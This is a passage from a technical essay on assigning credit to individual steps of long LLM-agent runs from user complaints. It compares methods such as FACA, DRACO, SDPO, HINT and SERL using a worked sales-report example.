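For "it went wrong after the search", a program could test the five steps after each of the two searches, steps 11–15 and 23–27. This requires continuations only from the ends of steps 10, 15, 22 and 27. With the invented values, the chance of success falls by 0.50 over the first window and by 0.25 over the second. Eight continuations from each place would correctly rank the first drop as larger about 81% of the time, and 32 would about 96% of the time. Using 32 would take about 3,800 agent steps, compared with 36,000 for testing every step equally often. The program could then divide the first window further to find step 12.

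The program should also estimate the chance of success at the start of the task, in case the complaint points to the wrong place. If it considered only the exchange-rate search, it would measure a real drop of 0.25 in steps 23–27 and might stop there. But the chance of success fell from 0.80 to zero over the whole run, so a drop of 0.55 would still be unexplained, which is a good reason to search the other steps.

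Some complaints could also supply the missing test of the result. If the user says "these are last year's numbers", a program can check whether the report from each continuation uses 2025 figures. A report that passes might still contain other errors, but checking for the problem in the complaint may be enough to locate it.

The results with random segments show that the choice of segment matters, but not that a user would choose better than a judge. To test that, researchers could give the same judge the same failed runs with and without the user's complaint, allow the same number of continuations in each case, and compare how much of the lost chance of success the judge locates.

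## Turning a complaint into a training signal for particular steps

Choosing good steps to test helps little if nobody can replay the run or check its result automatically. For a one-off sales report, the user's remark may be the only evidence. Training on it makes some of the agent's tokens more probable and others less probable, but a remark that names no step doesn't indicate which tokens to change. Some methods apply the feedback to whatever the agent did just before it, and others rely on a person or a model to identify the faulty step. A newer group of methods compares the model's predictions with and without the feedback and adjusts the probabilities of tokens where the predictions differ.

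### Blaming what came just before

In TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval. People take a moment to react, so each signal usually concerns something slightly earlier. TAMER therefore divides the signal among recent time steps. If F(d) is the probability that a person reacts within *d* seconds, a step that began *a* seconds before the signal and ended *b* seconds before it gets the share

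F(a) − F(b).

If reaction times are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, a step that ran from 0.5 to 0.35 seconds before the signal gets a quarter of the credit.

The rule suits people who react within about a second. If delays were spread evenly over the much longer range that Castillo and Hartson found, the rule would divide a complaint about a typical Claude Code session among roughly 55 steps.

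Robot researchers later used speech in the same way. In OLAF (2023), a person stops the robot and says what it should have done, and a language model picks better actions for the moments before the stop. In Yell At Your Robot (2024), a spoken correction temporarily replaces the instruction from a high-level model to the robot's movement controller. The researchers then train the high-level model to give the corrected instruction. In both systems the person speaks while watching the robot make the mistake, so the timing of the remark is a good clue to which action it is about.

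### The user's next message

In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents that talk with customers. Their method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), treats everything the agent does between two user messages as one segment and uses the next message to rate it. The segment gets +1 if the user confirms something, ends the conversation or supplies information the agent asked for. It gets −1 if the user challenges a proposal, asks for clarification or changes their mind, even if the agent did nothing to cause the change. It gets 0 if the message is vague.

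FACA compares the rating with those of other attempts at the same task at the same point in the conversation. It then adds the result to the usual advantage from the final outcome:

A(k, q) = A_outcome(k) + λ · (f(k, q) − mean_q) / std_q.

Here f(k, q) is the rating of segment *q* in attempt *k*, and the mean and standard deviation cover the attempts that reached segment *q*. The main experiments use λ = 0.5.

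The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on airline and shop conversations and tested them on nine sets of customer-service tasks. Compared with training on outcomes alone, FACA raised the smaller model's success rate by 5.91 percentage points, from 34.66% to 40.57%, and the larger model's by 10.22 points, from 42.51% to 52.73%, averaged over three training runs. Most of the improvement came from two sets of telecom tasks. On one of them, the larger model's success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6%. Without those two sets, the gains shrink to about 2.7 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger.

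A plausible explanation for the telecom results is that customers in those tasks carry out operations on their own phones and report what happened, so their next message often shows whether the agent's last instruction worked. In other tasks, the important action may be a database change that the customer can't see.

To test whether the timing mattered, Zhao and colleagues changed the ratings in otherwise identical training of the smaller model:

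| Ratings used in training | Average of nine task sets | Average of two telecom sets |
|---|---|---|
| None, outcome only | 34.70% | 30.26% |
| Applied to the preceding segment | 39.37% | 47.37% |
| Shifted by one segment | 33.92% | 29.39% |
| Random | 32.66% | 26.32% |
| Reversed | 15.08% | 17.11% |

Shifting the ratings by one segment erased the gain. This is unusually direct evidence that the location of feedback matters, but each row comes from a single training run. The model trained on the shifted ratings also left part of one task set unfinished, and the unfinished tasks counted as failures. They can't explain the gap, because models of this size solve only about 3% of that set.

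A language model played the users and also wrote a private label for each message, such as "challenge the solution". FACA used the label instead of interpreting the words. Real users don't supply labels, and their complaints are noisier.

In the sales run, the user speaks only at the start and the end, so the preceding segment is the whole run. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts, and users accept the three correct reports and complain about the five wrong ones. The ratings have a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.97, so a failed run's rating normalises to −0.77. This equals the run's GRPO advantage because the ratings match the outcomes. Every token in all 48 steps of a failed run therefore gets a total of −0.77 + 0.5 × (−0.77), or −1.16. FACA would penalise both the wrong file at step 12 and the correct currency conversion at step 23 1.5 times as much as GRPO alone would.

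### Having a model name the place

An alternative is to ask a model to quote the faulty words. In *TEXT2GRAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a critique of an answer and then list the answer's good and poor passages. Each token gets a reward of +1 if it is in a good passage, −1 if it is in a poor one, and 0 otherwise. A smaller model learns to produce the critique and the lists, and its labels supply the rewards during training.

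The smaller model's labels matched GPT-4o's better on code than on general questions. On code, 84% of the tokens it marked as poor were in passages GPT-4o also marked as poor, and it found 71% of the tokens GPT-4o marked as poor. On general questions, the figures were 46% and 22%. GPT-4o's labels can also be wrong, although their reported agreement with human annotators was 82–94%, depending on the task.

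Training with these rewards raised a Llama model's average score on four sets of Python problems from 61.1% to 66.1%. A standard method that gives one score per answer reached 62.5%. When GPT-4o labelled passages without first writing a critique, the trained model scored 59.2%, lower than before training. Poorly placed rewards may have caused the drop, but removing the critique changed both which passages GPT-4o chose and how accurately the smaller model found them.

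Text2Grad also passes part of each reward back to earlier tokens. With typical settings, a token 20 places before a poor one gets about 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the penalty. That may help if the mistake began a few words earlier. In the sales run, thousands of tokens could separate the table at step 40 from the file choice at step 12, so almost none of the penalty would reach the cause.

### From failed criteria to steps

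Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, apply explicit locations to long agent runs. A judge model writes criteria for a task, marks each one as passed, failed or not applicable, and cites the steps that justify the verdict. The method drops criteria that every attempt passed. If *p* passed criteria and *f* failed ones cite step *j*, the step's quality is

Q_j = p / (p + f).

A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. In a run with a negative advantage, each step has the weight w_j = 1 − Q_j, so bad steps take more of the penalty. In a run with a positive advantage the weight is Q_j. The advantage of every token in step *j* is then

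a_j = A · N · w_j / (n_j · Σ w),

where A is the advantage of the whole run, N is the number of tokens in its steps, n_j is the number in step *j*, and the sum runs over all the steps. This moves the penalty between steps but keeps the total the same.

Suppose the judge fails the sales run on "uses figures for 2025" and cites steps 12 and 26. It passes the run on "converts the currency correctly" and "presents the figures accurately", citing steps 23 and 40. If all steps have the same length and the run's advantage is −0.77, the result is:

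| Steps | Verdict | Weight | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 26 | Cited for a failure | 1 | −1.54 |
| 23 and 40 | Cited for a pass | 0 | 0 |
| The other 44 | Not cited | 0.5 | −0.77 |

The judge's verdicts protect the correct conversion and double the penalty on the steps that contributed to the failure. But the 44 uncited steps still receive 92% of the total penalty, because the method treats a step without a verdict as average. Longer runs with few citations would have the same problem.

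When the fault is an omission, the judge has to decide where the missing action belonged. In the sales run, for example, no step meets the criterion "checks which year the file covers". The failure lowers the run's reward, but the formula can move the penalty only to steps the judge cites. The judge could reasonably cite step 12, where the agent should have checked before using the file, or step 26, where it ignored the dates.

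On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, DRACO raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B from 69.4% to 85.3% without any automatic test of success during training. GRPO with such a test reached 80.0%. Dividing the penalty among steps accounted for 3.2 points of DRACO's result. When all tasks shared one fixed list of criteria, dividing the penalty added only 0.8 points, and on a harder set of tasks it lowered the score by 1.1 points. Vague criteria give the judge little basis for citing a particular step.

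Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't establish that credit goes to the right steps. They also had the trained model judge its own runs, which cut the cost by about four fifths. In a comparison of single verdicts, it passed 30.4% of the criteria that the stronger judge had failed, so it would leave many faulty steps without a citation for failure.

A developer could turn a user's complaint into one of the judge's criteria. For example, "These are last year's numbers" could become "the report uses 2025 figures". The judge would then have the user's evidence about the fault, but would still have to find the steps responsible.

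### Putting a hint at the faulty turn

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly by inserting hints at chosen points in a run. In the company's example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist. The training program inserts a reminder at that turn, with a list of the available tools, and recalculates the model's predictions. The nonexistent tool becomes less probable and a valid one more probable. Training then moves the model's predictions without the hint towards its predictions with the hint, for that turn only. The reward for the whole run still applies separately.

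This protects the hundreds of valid calls that followed, if the hint is in the right place. Here, the error message "Tool not found" makes that place easy to find. Cursor also used the method for coding style and communication, but its account doesn't explain how the engineers chose those turns or measure the effect of the hints separately. In the sales run, someone would have to identify step 12 before inserting the hint "check that the file covers 2025".

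*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the hints from the user's next message. A judge model rates the message as positive, negative or neutral and decides whether it contains a useful correction. If it does, the judge shortens the correction to a hint, which the program applies to the preceding turn. One of the paper's examples is "you should have checked the file first".

The word "first" in that sentence refers to something the agent should have done earlier, possibly many steps before. The program would still attach the hint to the turn just before the user's reply, which in the sales run is the delivery of the report at step 48. The content of the hint would be right, but the program would have chosen that step only because it was closest to the reply.

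The personal-assistant tests didn't reveal this problem because they concerned features of the reply itself. Simulated students wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists, simulated teaching assistants wanted detailed grading, and simulated teachers wanted friendly comments. Training was complete when the agent's first reply suited the user in three consecutive sessions:

| Signal from the user's reply | Sessions needed, one shared model | Sessions needed, separate models |
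|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Both | 10.3 | 15.0 |

Hints alone were slowest, probably because many replies contain no usable correction. Adding hints to the ratings helped, so a developer who collects complaints should keep both the user's approval or disapproval and the details of the complaint.

### Comparing predictions with and without the feedback

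Self-distillation from feedback doesn't require anyone to name a place. The model answers a request and receives feedback, and a program then calculates how probable each token of the original answer would have been with the feedback in the prompt. The model doesn't write a new answer. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The score of token *y_t* is

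log π(y_t | x, f, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t),

where *x* is the request, *f* is the feedback and y_<t is everything the model wrote before that token. A negative score means that the feedback makes the token less probable, and training lowers its probability accordingly. Unlike a process reward model, the method needs no separately trained scorer. Researchers call the model with the feedback the teacher and the model without it the student.

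Suppose the choice at step 12 of the sales run depends on one token in the file name, which had a probability of 0.7. Adding "these are last year's numbers" to the prompt lowers the probability to 0.1, so the score is log(0.1/0.7), or −1.95. The vague complaint "this is wrong" might lower the probability only to 0.6, for a score of −0.15. The clear complaint produces a penalty about 13 times as large, although neither complaint mentions step 12.

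SDPO also scores alternatives among the 100 most probable tokens at each position. If the clear complaint raises the probability of opening the 2025 file from 0.2 to 0.8, that choice scores +1.39. The agent can therefore learn which file to open as well as which to avoid.

But the same complaint may lower the probability of later steps too. At step 40, the model with the complaint in its prompt would probably go back for the right file instead of writing the table. The table would then get a large negative score even though its only fault came from step 12. And if a user wrongly blames the exchange rates, the probability of the correct conversion at step 23 might fall from 0.9 to 0.3, for a score of −1.10. The calculation measures how much the feedback changes each prediction, which doesn't show whether the feedback is true or whether the step caused the error or followed from it.

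One of the paper's examples shows how precisely feedback can locate a change. A user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*, and Qwen3-8B writes one. The feedback is "Don't include n." The model's disagreement falls on only a few tokens and shows how to change the end of the range. But the original function fulfilled the request. The feedback added a new requirement, and training on it would teach the model to leave out *n* when a later user makes the original request.

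In the main coding experiment, the feedback was failed tests and error messages from the computing environment. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's success rate to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. To find out how much locating the error contributed, Hübotter and colleagues gave every token in an answer the average of that answer's token scores. This did worse than separate scores but still beat GRPO. Some of SDPO's improvement therefore comes from better information about the answer as a whole and doesn't depend on locating the error.

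After 60 training steps, the model reached 39.9% with only the environment's messages as feedback, 42.6% with only a successful answer of its own, and 48.3% with both. SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, apparently because a model that small is less able to work out from feedback what it did wrong.

### Credit for words that fit any problem

In May 2026, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, questioned what these scores measure. If the model's predictions with and without feedback are consistent with a single probability distribution, the token scores of an answer *y* add up to

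log [P(z | x, y) / P(z | x)],

where *z* is the feedback and *x* the request. A token then earns credit by making the feedback easier to predict, and it can do this without having anything to do with the particular problem.

In the paper's example, a model chooses the wrong algorithm for a problem about binary strings. The word "import" and the stock phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" get about as much credit as words that matter to the solution. To correct this, the researchers calculate each token's probability given the same answer and feedback but a different request. They then subtract a fraction of the logarithm of that probability from the token's credit. A stock phrase remains probable under another request, so it loses more credit than a word specific to the problem. After the correction, the wrong algorithm choice gets negative credit.

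The corrected method, CREDIT, had the best overall results on coding, science and tool-use tasks, but improved little on SDPO where SDPO was already strong. Shen and colleagues illustrate the change in location with examples, which show that the problem occurs but not how often.

The probability formula also suits complaints less well than some other kinds of feedback. In the science and tool-use tests, the feedback was a correct answer or the expected tool call, and a token that makes a correct answer easier to predict is usually good. But opening the 2024 file makes the complaint "these are last year's numbers" easier to predict, so on a strict reading, the formula would give the mistake a positive score. The mistake gets the −1.95 in the example above only if the model treats the complaint as advice for a better attempt. SDPO's prompt encourages this by telling the model to solve the original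 question correctly.

### When more information makes the agent worse

SDPO's original experiments used single answers. For a run with many turns, the obvious extension is to show the teacher a complete successful run of the same task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, found that this made a 4-billion-parameter agent worse than it had been before training:

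| Training method | Shop customer service | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.2% | 21.8% |
| Teacher sees a successful run | 22.5% | 17.4% |
| Teacher sees the environment's reply to that turn | 30.4% | 37.5% |
| GRPO, eight attempts per task | 33.2% | 65.0% |
| HINT, one attempt per task | 34.9% | 68.8% |

The researchers' explanation is that the teacher rewards the agent for copying a successful run. If a successful sales run looked up exchange rates before searching for files, a teacher given that run might penalise the agent for searching for files first, at step 6, although either order works.

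HINT has the agent's model read the finished run and its outcome and write a short diagnosis of each turn. The teacher for a turn receives the diagnosis, the environment's reply and the outcome, but none of the later actions. For step 12, the diagnosis might be "the file covers 2024, but the request was for 2025". HINT needs only one attempt, so it suits a task like this report, which nobody will request repeatedly.

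Liu and colleagues also measured which parts of the agent's output received the training signal. In one case, the agent made up a customer's name and postcode instead of asking for them, and the environment replied "user not found". A teacher given only this reply concentrated the signal on the made-up details. With HINT's diagnosis, the signal shifted to the choice of tool, which was the real mistake. Over all turns in which the agent chose the wrong tool, the share of the signal on the tool's name rose from 2.2% to 37.6%, while the share on the details fell from 39.8% to 9.1%.

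This is better evidence of correct location than a task score, but it only covers location within a turn already known to be wrong. It doesn't test whether HINT can find the faulty step in a run, such as step 12 rather than step 40. One researcher checked 75 diagnoses and judged 58.6% correct, 9.3% partly correct, 17.3% wrong and 14.7% useless. A recurring mistake was to identify the latest turn as the cause instead of an earlier decision. The model also produced these diagnoses without any input from users' complaints.

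### Which feedback, and where to insert it

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *What and When to Distill*, compared several kinds of feedback within one training method, SERL. The final reward decides whether to encourage or discourage a run's actions, and the comparison of predictions decides only how strongly. For each token of an action, the weight is

w = exp(sign(A) · Δ),

where A is the run's advantage and Δ is the SDPO score. The method then clips the weight to keep it within set limits.

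In a failed sales run, the clear complaint would give the wrong file a weight of exp(1.95), or about 7, and the vague one would give it 1.17. The experiments used a clipping threshold of 0.2. If that keeps weights between 0.8 and 1.2, the clear complaint's weight would drop to 1.2, while the vague one's would stay at 1.17. Clipping would therefore limit the harm from a false complaint, but it would also remove nearly all the advantage of a clear one.

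The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and on the shopping tasks:

| What the teacher sees | ALFWorld | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra (GRPO) | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| The environment's immediate response | 90.0% | 80.1% |
| The next observation | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| The rest of the run | 83.1% | 76.6% |
| A successful run and the immediate response | 90.4% | 81.3% |
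| A successful run, the rest of the run and the immediate response | 76.1% | 77.0% |

Giving the teacher more information didn't reliably help. Showing it a successful run along with the immediate response did no harm, unlike in the HINT experiments, perhaps because the reward still controlled the direction of the updates. Without that control, SDPO reached only 33.3% on ALFWorld and 0% on shopping.

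Li and colleagues also compared inserting feedback at every step with inserting it once for each group of similar states. On the shopping tasks, grouping changed the success rate by between −1.5 and +3.4 points, depending on the feedback. Grouping seemed to help most when the teacher saw a lot of partly redundant information. These differences are too small and mixed to support a general rule about where to insert feedback.

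A complaint about a finished report comes after the run has ended, rather than immediately after the faulty step. In the closest test, the teacher received another model's assessment of the completed run. SERL reached 86.7% on ALFWorld and 78.1% on shopping with assessments from Kimi-K2.6, but only 76.4% and 69.2% with assessments from a much weaker model. A developer would likewise need a capable model, or a tracing method such as SIRCA, to turn the user's complaint into a note about step 12.

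### Training on a better second attempt

A model can also learn from a complaint without locating the error. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, let the model revise its answer after a judge's critique, then train it to produce the revised answer from the original request alone. Each revision's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If the sales agent succeeds in three of eight first attempts and every revision succeeds, each revision has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. If the revisions were compared with one another instead, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing. A second version of the method trains the model to predict the critique.

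*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter condition for mathematics problems. It uses feedback only when every attempt at a problem has failed, and the model learns from new attempts only if an automatic checker confirms that some of them are correct. On eight benchmarks, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.3%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO and 38.8% for SDPO.

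In the sales report example, the agent could try again with the complaint in its prompt, and the developer could train on the new run if its figures were for 2025. A false complaint would then be less dangerous than in SDPO, because it couldn't change the model without a confirmed improvement. But someone has to check the new report, and the training may reward irrelevant differences between the runs as well as choosing the right file.

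### Better scores and correct locations

A model can improve even if its training blames the wrong step. If the penalty for the sales report fell mainly on the table at step 40, the agent might learn to check the year before writing tables. Later reports would improve, while its careless choice of files at step 12 stayed the same. Most of the evidence for these methods can't distinguish this from correct location:

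| Method | What determines the location | Source of the feedback in the main tests | Evidence about the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACA | The order of the conversation | Simulated users | Gain disappears when ratings shift by one segment |
| Text2Grad | GPT-4o, then a model trained on its labels | GPT-4o | Agreement with GPT-4o and human annotators |
| DRACO | Steps cited by a judge | A model judge | Mainly task scores |
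| Composer 2.5 | Not stated | Hints of unstated origin | None published |
| OpenClaw-RL | The order of the conversation | Simulated users and tool results | Mainly task scores |
| SDPO | Changes in token probabilities | Tests, error messages and the model's own solutions | Examples, and a comparison with averaged scores |
| HINT | A diagnosis of each turn, then changes in token probabilities | The agent's own model | Share of the signal on the tool's name |
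| SERL | Changes in the probabilities of action tokens | Mainly the environment | Mainly task scores |

None of these main tests used real users' complaints about long agent runs, and their task scores were mixed. SDPO clearly beat GRPO on code but not in the mathematics comparison. On the shopping tasks, one version of self-distillation from the environment's replies improved the agent, but with another version the agent never succeeded.

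Researchers could test this more directly on failed runs with measured prefix values. They could collect a complaint about each run, calculate how much of the penalty each method puts on each step, and compare this with where the agent lost its chance of success. In the sales run, the penalty should fall mostly on step 12 and not at all on step 23. Repeating the calculation with the complaint replaced by "this is wrong" would show how much the user's own words helped to place the penalty.
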